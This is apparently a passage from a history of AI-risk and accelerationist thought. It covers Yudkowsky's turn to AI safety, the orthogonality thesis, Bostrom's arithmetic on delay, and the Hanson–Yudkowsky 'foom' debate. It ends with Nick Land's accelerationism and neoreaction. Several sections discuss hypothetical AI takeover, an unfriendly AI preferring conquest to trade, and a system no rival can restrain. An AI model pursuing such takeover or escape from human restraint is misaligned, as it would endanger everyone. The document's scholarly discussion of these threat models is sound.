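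He traces the final break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write in 2002, in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any mind planning it. Until then, he had thought about intelligence by contrasting it with natural selection. With this third example, he saw that all three limited the future to a narrow range of the possible outcomes. He called anything that did this an optimisation process. Such a process needed a model of which actions led to which outcomes, and a way of ranking those outcomes, which the model did not determine. He looked again at the AI he had wanted to build in 1997 and concluded that, so far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

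In late 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky decided to stop trying to build AGI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he explains that he had been treating the future as indestructible, much as a teenager who won't wear a seat belt doesn't really believe in car accidents. He now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that even the best available project would protect nobody if it wasn't good enough. He lost standing among people who wanted to build AGI when he said he wasn't ready to write code, because they judged each other by their projects.

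Putting safety first also meant giving up the race, as Shane Legg objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Legg thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving that problem first would probably lose to somebody who didn't. Yudkowsky replied that the goal was part of the design and could not be added as a module, and that a builder watching his rivals could not see what the problem required. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Legg's objection, because a careful group that finishes second makes no one safer unless the winner uses its work.

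By May 2004 the danger had become the centre of Yudkowsky's work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that choosing something nice for an AI to do was only moderately difficult, and that the hard part was giving it any lasting goal that didn't automatically wipe out the human species. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 2001 he had mentioned a similar scenario, in which an AI turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem, but as the kind of objection a sceptic would raise. He had also changed his mind about computing power, and now thought that more of it made it easier to destroy humanity by accident and didn't help make AI friendly.

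He still distrusted, as he had in 1998, any list of values that programmers might write down. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Where people's wishes remained too confused to predict, it should leave the matter alone or shut down safely. He still wanted the machine to correct its makers' moral mistakes, but he no longer expected it to learn how from the universe itself.

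The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that Yudkowsky and many other early rationalists learned some of their core lessons from disagreeing with religious believers, often including their parents and their own childhood selves. This description fits this episode well, in which Yudkowsky lost his faith that something wiser would make everything turn out right.

### The orthogonality thesis

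In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that levels of intelligence and final goals can in principle be combined more or less freely. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money or electricity, which it may want as a means. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

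The argument for the thesis starts by defining intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A planner with that skill has to predict what each available action would lead to and, separately, score the results. Getting better at prediction does not change the scores. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, it will search for losing moves just as hard as it searched for winning ones, and better search makes it better at either. This seems to remain true however large or fast the planner is.

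The best-known reply comes from moral realists, who believe that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks. They argue that people discover facts by thinking, so a far better thinker should discover the moral ones, and minds that began with different goals should converge. Bostrom had already conceded much of this in 1998, when he allowed that a superintelligence could recognise good and bad. Realists must also show that recognising a moral fact makes any mind act on it. Pain is their most promising example, because perhaps nobody can fully understand what agony is like without seeing a reason to stop it. Yudkowsky had once thought that the experience of pleasure was among the best candidates for something desirable in itself. But a machine might predict everything that people in pain do without having any experience that moved it to help.

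Another reply is that the conclusion depends entirely on how intelligence is defined. Ordinary people would hesitate to call someone intelligent who spent a lifetime counting blades of grass, because they expect intelligence to include some judgement about what is worth doing. Philosophers can define the word to include that judgement, but this doesn't remove the danger, because a machine that lacked it and was superb at planning could still outmanoeuvre everybody.

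Others doubt that minds divide neatly into a planner and a goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's memoir called Roko objected that his own mind didn't work as Yudkowsky described, and that he had seen no evidence that self-improving minds would turn into pure optimisers. Nick Land later rejected orthogonality for a different reason, arguing that intelligence has its own drive towards more intelligence.

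The thesis is probably true as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't predict which goals AI developers are likely to produce. They might get decent goals easily, or by luck. The thesis does rule out Yudkowsky's 1997 plan to build the mind first and trust it to find the goals.

### What a delay costs

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom widened the worry about extinction to include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In one of his examples, which closely resembled the scenario Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2001, a superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who set it the problem. He argued that people could not manage such risks by trial and error, as they do most others, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. He wanted governments and researchers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective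 ones, a policy he called differential technological development, rather than halt technology in general.

*Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, argues that anyone who wants to maximise happiness should care far more about safety than speed, even though delay has enormous consequences. The paper begins with those consequences. Stars burn energy that could be supporting happy lives, and Bostrom conservatively estimated that each second of delay in settling other galaxies loses a hundred trillion potential lives.

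His reason was that the resources will last a very long time. Suppose they last about a billion years. A delay of ten million years then costs

10 million ÷ 1 billion = 1%

of everything humanity could achieve. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains at least as much, so it is worth a delay of ten million years. If humanity would otherwise have only a 50% chance of surviving, the same cut is worth almost twice that delay, because one extra point is then a larger share of the chance that remains. A delay of a single year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just one part in a billion.

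That conclusion depends heavily on counting people who do not exist yet. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom's paper. Count only people alive now, and suppose that a safe superintelligence would put an end to natural death. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay costs

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

of them. It is then worth waiting a year only if doing so cuts the risk of everyone's death by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

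| Delay | Cut in risk needed, counting all possible future people | Cut in risk needed, counting only people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0000001 percentage points | 0.75 percentage points |
| 10 years | 0.000001 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 1 percentage point | No cut is enough, because they will all have died |

Counting only the living makes the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay 7.5 million times larger. People who count this way can still favour either delay or speed, depending on how dangerous they think AI is and how fast research can make it safer. Someone who thinks the risk is 20%, and that another year of research would bring it down to 18%, should still wait. But a person who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should not wait, because even removing it completely would save fewer lives than would be lost during the delay.

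Bostrom recognised in 2003 that people who care only about those who already exist have reason to want both speed and safety. He took up their point of view at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy young adult's, they could expect about 1,400. On those figures, building it would lengthen the average life compared with never building it, unless the chance of catastrophe was above roughly 97%. When Bostrom modelled waiting while safety research improved, he often found it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

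Neither calculation shows that a delay would make anyone safer. Yudkowsky had been in a hurry in 1998 because he thought waiting raised the risk. Bostrom's argument supports slowing down only if one believes that people would use the extra time well.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the case against precaution

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up some technologies. Muehlhauser traces this idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who recommended in 1863 that humanity relinquish its machines. Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired magazine published in April 2000, grew out of his meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines. Joy read Kurzweil and Moravec, took their forecasts seriously and was horrified. He was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because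 their products might copy themselves. An atomic bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort, but a small group might need only knowledge to start a plague. He therefore proposed limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would need something like a totalitarian state to enforce it. He argued that it would also deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as an agreement not to build machines that could reproduce in the wild. He otherwise trusted in defence, pointing out that programmers had largely kept up with computer viruses. But they did this by studying each new virus after it appeared, which works only if people survive the first attack.

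Max More drew up the proactionary principle in 2004 in response to advocates of caution. Many environmentalists supported the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires the people who want to introduce a technology to show that it is safe. More thought this took account of the harm that new things do but ignored the harm that they prevent. A regulator who keeps a good drug off the market also causes deaths, for example, but nobody can name the victims. More's principle put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to restrict a technology. Under it, decision-makers should weigh the harm a restriction would cause, including the benefits people would lose, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider restrictions only when a harm was both severe and reasonably probable.

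Max More developed the principle after the Extropy Institute held an online conference to oppose conservative critics of biotechnology, so he had medicine in mind at least as much as AI. The principle is sensible for medicine, since doctors can withdraw a harmful drug and learn from what went wrong.

Bostrom wanted the same future as More. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) he traced the hope of improving the human organism back past Darwin to the French materialists. His definition of existential risk covers a world in which people live on but never become posthuman, so a permanent ban of the kind Joy's critics feared could count as an existential catastrophe. He also counted the benefits lost to delay, which More said regulators fail to do, and arrived at a far larger figure than any in More's examples.

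More and Bostrom disagreed about dangers that are unlikely or unproven but would leave no chance of recovery. In 2004 a hostile superintelligence was hypothetical, and nobody could show that it was probable, so under More's rule it ranked below diseases that were already killing people. Bostrom's reasoning gave it priority because even a small chance of losing the whole future outweighed any ordinary harm. More's rule gives poor guidance about a mistake that nobody can survive. But if a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk justifies a year's delay, as Bostrom's reasoning implies, then almost any restriction is justified as long as someone can imagine it helping, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

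## Rationalist blogs and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2006–2014

By 2006 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both argued that AI might destroy humanity, but to accept their argument, a reader had to take small probabilities seriously, trust arithmetic over common sense and put up with sounding odd. That November, they and the economist Robin Hanson, who had run the 1998 discussion of Vinge, started a blog that trained people to reason this way, although most of its posts were not about AI.

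Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* tentatively dates the first post on Overcoming Bias to 20 November. Three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog, named Hanson, Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the founders. All except McCluskey had contributed to the argument over Vinge, so the blog descends directly from the Extropian list. The blog belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that Bostrom directed.

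The blog's statement of purpose was about self-improvement and concluded that "trying is better than not trying" (quoted by a reader, nameandnature, 2008). Yudkowsky wrote for the blog almost daily, on probability, language, physics and morality, and readers came to call these posts the Sequences. In 2009, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and used the Sequences as its first material. The people who gathered around the two blogs became the rationalist community. Yudkowsky hoped they would be useful because, like Bostrom, he doubted that humanity could learn to manage AI by trial and error.

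### Habits of reasoning

In psychology, the "bias" in the blog's name means a systematic mistake in human thinking. Yudkowsky had already connected such mistakes with extinction in a book chapter he drafted that August, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He cited an experiment in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People who can't feel the difference between those numbers may not feel the difference between a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everybody. This gave safety advocates a way to explain why so few people were worried without conceding that there was little to worry about. But any belief can be challenged as the product of a bias. Hanson suspected that people are too ready to see history as leading to a final battle with a united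 enemy, which would make them too ready to fear AI.

The rationalists also learned to treat belief as a matter of degree, using Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem multiplies the odds someone gave before seeing some evidence by the strength of that evidence. Before anyone looks at a fair coin, the odds of heads are 1:1. One clue is twice as likely if the coin came up heads, and another is six times as likely if it came up tails, so the odds become

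1:1 × 2:1 × 1:6 = 2:6,

or a 25% chance of heads. Yudkowsky used similar figures in a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). This habit let safety advocates give a probability to something that had never happened and adjust it as they learned more, without waiting for proof. The theorem doesn't provide the starting odds, however. Everyone knows them for a coin, and nobody knows them for an AI that takes over the world.

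Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Hanson and Yudkowsky both applied it to cryonics. Hanson calculated that, at 2008 prices, cryonics was a good deal for someone on a typical American income who would enjoy living in the future, even if it had only a 5% chance of working. Yudkowsky was paying about $300 a year for cryonics membership and life insurance. By the same reasoning, a 5% chance of human extinction is worth a great deal of work to prevent. Someone who has used this reasoning to decide to be frozen is unlikely to dismiss AI risk because it sounds like science fiction.

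Yudkowsky saw cryonics as a test of whether people would follow a good argument to a strange conclusion. Only about 1,400 people worldwide had signed up, and he thought at most a quarter of them had done so for systematically rational reasons. Few people would have worked on AI safety in 2008 without a willingness to accept strange conclusions. But a strange conclusion can also be a sign that an argument contains a mistake nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky's own 1997 proof that he should build a superintelligence, whatever it might do to humanity, was an example. The blogs' openness to odd ideas also attracted some early followers of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement.

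The blogs' readers included people who worked in philanthropy. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a staff member at the charity evaluator wrote that everything they knew about AI risk came from the two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. The writer was interested partly because many people in the community thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible.

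### Hanson's case for many winners

According to Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI, written by hand, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, an event participants called "foom". Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

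Hanson opened the main exchange in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that improve its other tools. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to continue until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But their inventions didn't make them much faster at inventing, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

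Hanson also argued from economic history. By his count, world economic growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the first humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking new land and neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained from industrialising early, but it needed the rest of northern Europe as a market and a supplier. First movers won a smaller share each time, which Hanson put down to know-how leaking more easily. He expected the next jump to follow this pattern, with many firms trading partial advances.

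Hanson thought the jump in economic growth would most likely come from software copies of human brains, and that the world economy might then double every one to twelve months.

### Yudkowsky's case for one

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was looking at the wrong history. Natural selection had designed human brains, and those brains had produced farming, science and computers, but no inventor had ever been able to use an invention to redesign their own brain. Engelbart's tools, for example, hadn't changed his brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code, he argued, would be improving its own ability to make further improvements.

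He compared this to a bond. If an investor spends the interest, it adds the same amount every year. If the investor reinvests it, wealth *y* grows according to

d*y*/d*t* = *my*,

where *m* is the interest rate, and the result is exponential growth. Human technology had already grown roughly exponentially with the same brains doing all the research. Yudkowsky argued that it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers were doing the research themselves. He expected such a process either to die out quickly or to explode, because steady growth in between would need an exact balance.

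Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later expressed this with a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. For an AI, it stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. As a simplified illustration, if the first improvement is worth one unit, the total is

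1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is a half, the total never passes 2. If *k* is 1 or more, it has no limit.

| Value of *k* | Yudkowsky's name for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Improvements run out, and life goes on much as before |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single AI matters much |
| Far above 1 | Explosion | The first AI to get there leaves everyone else behind |

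Yudkowsky attributed the middle row to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. The speed also depends on how long each step takes. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a few neutrons were released late. If they had all been released at once, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood uranium well enough to control the reaction. Yudkowsky presented the value of *k* for AI as an open problem.

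His main evidence that *k* might be large was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species diverged only about five million years ago and share some 95% of their DNA. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, yet humans have science and chimpanzees do not. Successive gains in intelligence evidently didn't require ever more evolution, at least up to the human level. A computer program could also get more hardware in minutes by renting or stealing it, while evolution took millions of years to enlarge the brain.

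### The best objections on each side

Hanson thought culture explained why humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Once early humans could pass on what they learned, their knowledge accumulated, and chimpanzees couldn't copy them well enough to share the benefit. On this view, the brain only had to cross the threshold that made this possible, and there might not be a higher one. He also doubted that a better-designed mind would make up for a lack of knowledge. In a debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, he compared a mind to New York. Planners could easily design a city with a better street layout and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mostly for what is already in it.

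Yudkowsky answered that intelligence looked like a few large systems working together, and guessed that building it would take about ten more major insights. He said AI projects were more like separate species than trading partners, since they hardly used each other's work.

They also argued over how fast the growth would have to be. Hanson thought an AI that took over the world in about a week would have to increase its abilities by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or double them every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He expected years of ordinary progress up to a critical point, and said a take-off lasting two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson pointed out that two years might give the rest of the world time to notice the AI and destroy it.

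Hanson's best objection was that Yudkowsky had made up new concepts and tried them on a handful of events in the distant past, while economists had tested their ideas about growth on many cases. Dozens of factors usually speed each other up in a growing economy, and the result is still ordinary exponential growth. An explosion needs a feedback loop strong enough to overcome everything that slows growth, and Yudkowsky had not measured one.

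Yudkowsky's best objection was that all of Hanson's data came from a world in which human brains did the inventing. A trend can't show the effect of a feedback loop that didn't exist when the data were recorded. He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side compares the future to a different set of past events and insists that its own set is the right one. The complaint is fair, but it applies to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees as well as Hanson's with the Industrial Revolution. Hanson had the stronger case that foom was unlikely, but Yudkowsky had good reason not to rely much on an estimate as low as 1%.

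At the start of the Jane Street debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. By the end, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and 20 had become undecided. Hanson conceded during the debate that Yudkowsky might be right and said he was happy for people to work on the possibility. Both men reasoned from expected value, so they could disagree tenfold about the probability and still welcome that work.

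### Competition and control

The number of winners matters because it determines what could restrain a powerful AI. If one system gets far ahead of the rest of the world, its rivals can't restrain it, so the outcome depends on its goals, which someone has to get right beforehand. Law, property and competition might restrain thousands of AIs, much as they restrain companies, if the AIs and their owners need each other's products.

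Hanson worried that talk of a single winner could bring one about, because groups that believe they are in a total war stop sharing and race, which forces their rivals to do the same. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen when the leader was only modestly ahead, but thought that with AI, the leader would be able to take over regardless of what anyone believed. He argued that an unfriendly AI that valued trade at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000 would not choose trade. Hanson was also unhappy with Yudkowsky's remedy, an AI that worked out what humanity as a whole would want, and warned that many people would see even that as an act of war against them.

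MIRI's researchers still fear a system that nobody can restrain. Andreessen and Beff, who trust competition more than any central authority, are closer to Hanson. The resemblance may not reflect his influence, since distrust of central planning is much older than his blog and they could have learned it from many other economists. Competition between AIs also does not guarantee that humans will be safe. Yudkowsky noted in 2011 that even without a single winner, progress could leave behind everyone with a biological brain. Believing that one project will decide the future can also encourage haste, because it gives people a strong reason to want that project to be theirs.

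Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. AFP's September 2026 survey of the dispute describes several large companies competing to develop AI, and none has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Most of the knowledge in their models comes from text that people wrote, which fits Hanson's view that machines would have to inherit human knowledge. But Hanson had also suggested in 1999 that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a person in conversation, and programs that could do so came first.

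AI now helps to build its successors, as Yudkowsky expected, and METR credits that help with most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. So far the speed-up looks more gradual than explosive. Yudkowsky expected years of ordinary progress before the critical point, so this doesn't refute him, but each year that several companies stay close together makes a lone winner a little less likely. Neither man has conceded. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists Hanson as the guest on an April 2023 podcast called *Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong*.

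### Thiel, the Summits and a new name

In these years, people who feared superintelligence and people who looked forward to it still spoke at the same events and shared a donor. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006. Tyler Emerson, then the institute's director, told Fight Aging! that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by Yudkowsky's work (*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*).

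The first Singularity Summit took place that May, and *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* invited the Extropians' mailing list to attend. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the summit's founders, though Emerson said at the time that a Stanford programme was organising it and the institute was a co-sponsor. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* shows a mixed group of speakers. Kurzweil asked whether the take-off would be hard or soft, and Bostrom discussed existential risk. Max More asked whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom", as Yudkowsky had once assumed it would. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of the enterprise, gave a talk called *Being good enough*.

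The Singularity Summit became an annual event that regularly drew more than 800 people. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) lists Hanson, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel as speakers. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first major investor, through the 2010 Summit.

Thiel's support is easy to overstate. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* credited him with a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, but the institute thanked "matching fund donors" in the plural in its announcement, so he may have provided only part of it. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, puts his foundation's total at $1,627,000. That was a lot for a small institute, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that arrived later, has given nearly ten times as much.

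Thiel seems to have seen AI safety as one bold project among several, so his funding doesn't show that he shared Yudkowsky's fears. At a fundraising event in 2010, he offered to match guests' gifts to eight organisations. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, these included the Singularity Institute, the transhumanists of Humanity Plus and the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build communities at sea. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that Thiel thought technological change was obviously not accelerating. Thiel later became a critic of the AI safety camp.

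By then the word "Singularity" had become a problem for the Singularity Institute. Many people took it to mean Kurzweil's idea of ever-faster progress, and Yudkowsky joked that a better name would have been the Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions. Researchers had also said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded "partisan". In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had co-founded to promote fast-moving technologies, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January (MIRI, 2013). It had also passed its teaching of rationality to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and was left with the technical problem of making AI safe.

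## Accelerationist philosophy from Deleuze and Guattari to Nick Land, 1972–2017

A British critic applied the word "accelerationism" to an idea from French philosophy that the English philosopher Nick Land had already turned into a prediction about machines. The word came from neither the Extropians nor the rationalists. Effective accelerationism, one of whose founders cites Land, borrowed it in 2022.

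Accelerationism goes back to a paragraph in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) in which the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether it might be better to go further into the market and "accelerate the process".

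They called that process deterritorialisation, which means loosening people, things and desires from the places and customs that once determined their purpose. Suppose a family has worked the same lord's fields for generations. The lord sells the land, and the family moves to a city to work for whoever pays best. The fields can now become a factory or a golf course, and the children can become almost anything. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism did this more thoroughly than any earlier society, but also kept tying people down again. They wrote that perhaps the loosening had not gone far enough.

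This was an odd suggestion from left-wing writers, but it had a precedent. In 1848 Marx said he would vote for free trade because it would hasten the workers' revolution. Unlike many Marxists, Deleuze and Guattari did not expect capitalism to collapse under its own contradictions, so they had little reason to wait for the next crisis. Neon Vagabond's *Deleuze and Guattari*, a reader's guide, identifies their remark that "nothing has ever died of its own internal contradictions" as one that Land later used.

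In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land reprints the paragraph and says that Deleuze and Guattari "recommended" acceleration. The passage is more tentative than that, since it consists mostly of questions.

### The Warwick group

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In May 1994 he gave a talk there called "Meltdown" at Virtual Futures, a conference on technology and culture. "Meltdown" opens with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" as markets learn to manufacture intelligence. Its best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

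The talk has become a legend, and some details have changed in the retelling. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) has Land speaking at ten in the morning to people worn out by a rave. An attendee's outline in *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994* lists the writer Manuel DeLanda at ten and Land at five in the afternoon.

The next year's conference had nearly a hundred speakers and drew almost a thousand people to its Saturday evening session, according to Virtual Futures. Many of them apparently didn't believe that cyberspace was real. Times Higher Education's *Cyber seers* reported in 1995 that a new "tribe" of Land, the cultural theorist Sadie Plant and "70 per cent of the graduate school" had taken over as the department's radicals.

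Plant joined the department that autumn, and the group took the name Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU). *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA* (Evans, 2025) dates the CCRU to 1993, but the group's own account, in an email quoted in *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), begins in October 1995 and calls the unit "the name of a door". "Meltdown" is therefore older than the group often credited with its ideas. Plant and Land also co-wrote "Cyberpositive", an essay that Land's publisher, Urbanomic, counts among the texts in which accelerationism first took shape.

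Land left Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown after heavy amphetamine use, and later moved to Shanghai.

### Capital as an intelligence

Land's argument starts with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room at about the same temperature, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land takes deterritorialisation to be positive feedback.

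Land thinks capitalism is a self-reinforcing loop. Commerce pays for industry, and industry gives commerce more to sell. As machines take over more of the work, the loop depends less on anything outside it. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. The loop has no purpose except its own growth, and people have a role in it only while that growth depends on them.

The loop also becomes more intelligent, because firms that solve problems better make more money and can afford to solve more of them. On this view, AI is the form capital eventually takes rather than just another product. D'Ancona sums up this belief as "capitalism is AI" in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. A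 less literal reading, which doesn't require time travel, is that each stage of capitalism builds what the next one needs, so the whole history looks planned in hindsight.

Some of this is plausible. Markets do find answers that nobody in them planned, and AI companies now spend their revenue on computers to train better AI. But positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth. Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had not measured his feedback loop applies more strongly to Land, because Yudkowsky at least said which number would settle the question, while Land offers no number. Markets also reward what somebody will pay for, and so far the final buyers are people. Land allows for this with the word "temporary", but he doesn't explain how a market would work once people were gone.

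Land adds that people are running out of time to decide anything, because institutions need time to deliberate and faster technological change leaves them less of it. He writes that public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". If he is right, it is hard to see why anyone should recommend acceleration. Land answers that societies can still delay or partly offset the process, though not control it.

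### A critic's word, and the left's use of it

The novelist Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in 1967, but its present meaning comes from the British critic Benjamin Noys, who intended it as a criticism. Radical Philosophy's *A Marxist heresy?* traces this meaning to a book Noys published in 2010, though Monoskop's bibliography lists an earlier blog post, from October 2008. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, explains that Noys's definition covered not only Land but also *Anti-Oedipus* and other French works of the 1970s whose authors hoped to break through capitalism's limits by turning it against itself.

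Noys objected that such people expect good results from making things worse. In *Apocalypse, Tendency, Crisis*, an essay Eurozine reprinted in 2010, he traces this expectation to a religious idea of providence, in which history is bound to turn out in our favor. The objection is strong against anyone who promises a better society after the crash, but it hardly applies to Land, who makes no such promise.

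Some left-wing writers then adopted the word. Williams and Srnicek, in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), called for "an alternative modernity that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". They began with climate breakdown, which they thought existing politics could not handle. They wanted the left to stop resisting new technology and develop it for ends other than profit.

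Land replied that nobody can separate technological acceleration from capitalism, because anything able to keep society accelerating "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". By that definition, a socialist government that sped up technology would be a capitalist one. This definition makes his claim impossible to refute, but it doesn't show that Williams and Srnicek's plan would fail. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) makes a similar but broader complaint, that Land's position "immunizes itself against reasons".

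The writers who wanted to speed something up did not all want the same thing:

| Who | What should speed up | What it should lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Marx, 1848 | Free trade | A workers' revolution |
| Deleuze and Guattari, 1972 | Perhaps the market's loosening of old ties | Perhaps a way out of capitalism |
| Land, from the 1990s | Capitalism and technology as one process | Nothing beyond the process |
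| Williams and Srnicek, 2013 | Technology, under different politics | A modern society after capitalism |

Neo-Nazis use the word for something else again, terrorism meant to bring about social collapse.

The left-wing movement did not last long. By 2017, Land thought it had turned back into ordinary socialism, and Noys wrote in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that very few left-wing accelerationists seemed to remain.

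### Land's turn to neoreaction

In Shanghai, Land worked as a journalist and began to read Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* calls Yarvin "the closest thing there is to a founder" of neoreaction and Land its other main figure. Yarvin wanted to replace democratic governments with states run like companies. Land's long 2012 online essay *The Dark Enlightenment* gave the movement a philosophy and a second name. Its ideal state offers "No voice, free exit", meaning residents can't vote but can leave.

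This partly fits his account of capitalism. If capital drives history, a government that taxes productive people to support others slows that process, and Land thinks democracies do this constantly. But he also took up ideas that have little to do with feedback loops. Evans describes Land's enthusiasm for scientific racism and his speculation that settlers in space would become a separate species.

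In *On Nick Land* (Verso, 2017), McKenzie Wark describes a writer's career as a series of points at which other choices were possible, and rejects the idea that Land's later politics were there from the start. The Warwick group's history supports Wark. Mark Fisher, another member, became a well-known critic of neoliberalism. Land's own politics changed much more than his low opinion of humanity did. He had once advocated "feminist violence" and the overthrow of patriarchy, according to The New Yorker.

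### Contact with the rationalists

Neoreaction and the rationalist community overlapped slightly. In 2010, Yarvin publicly debated Hanson about Hanson's proposal to let betting markets choose government policies. Michael Anissimov, who had been the Singularity Institute's media director, later helped run a neoreactionary blog whose name, More Right, played on LessWrong. His earlier job at the institute is not evidence that it shared his politics.

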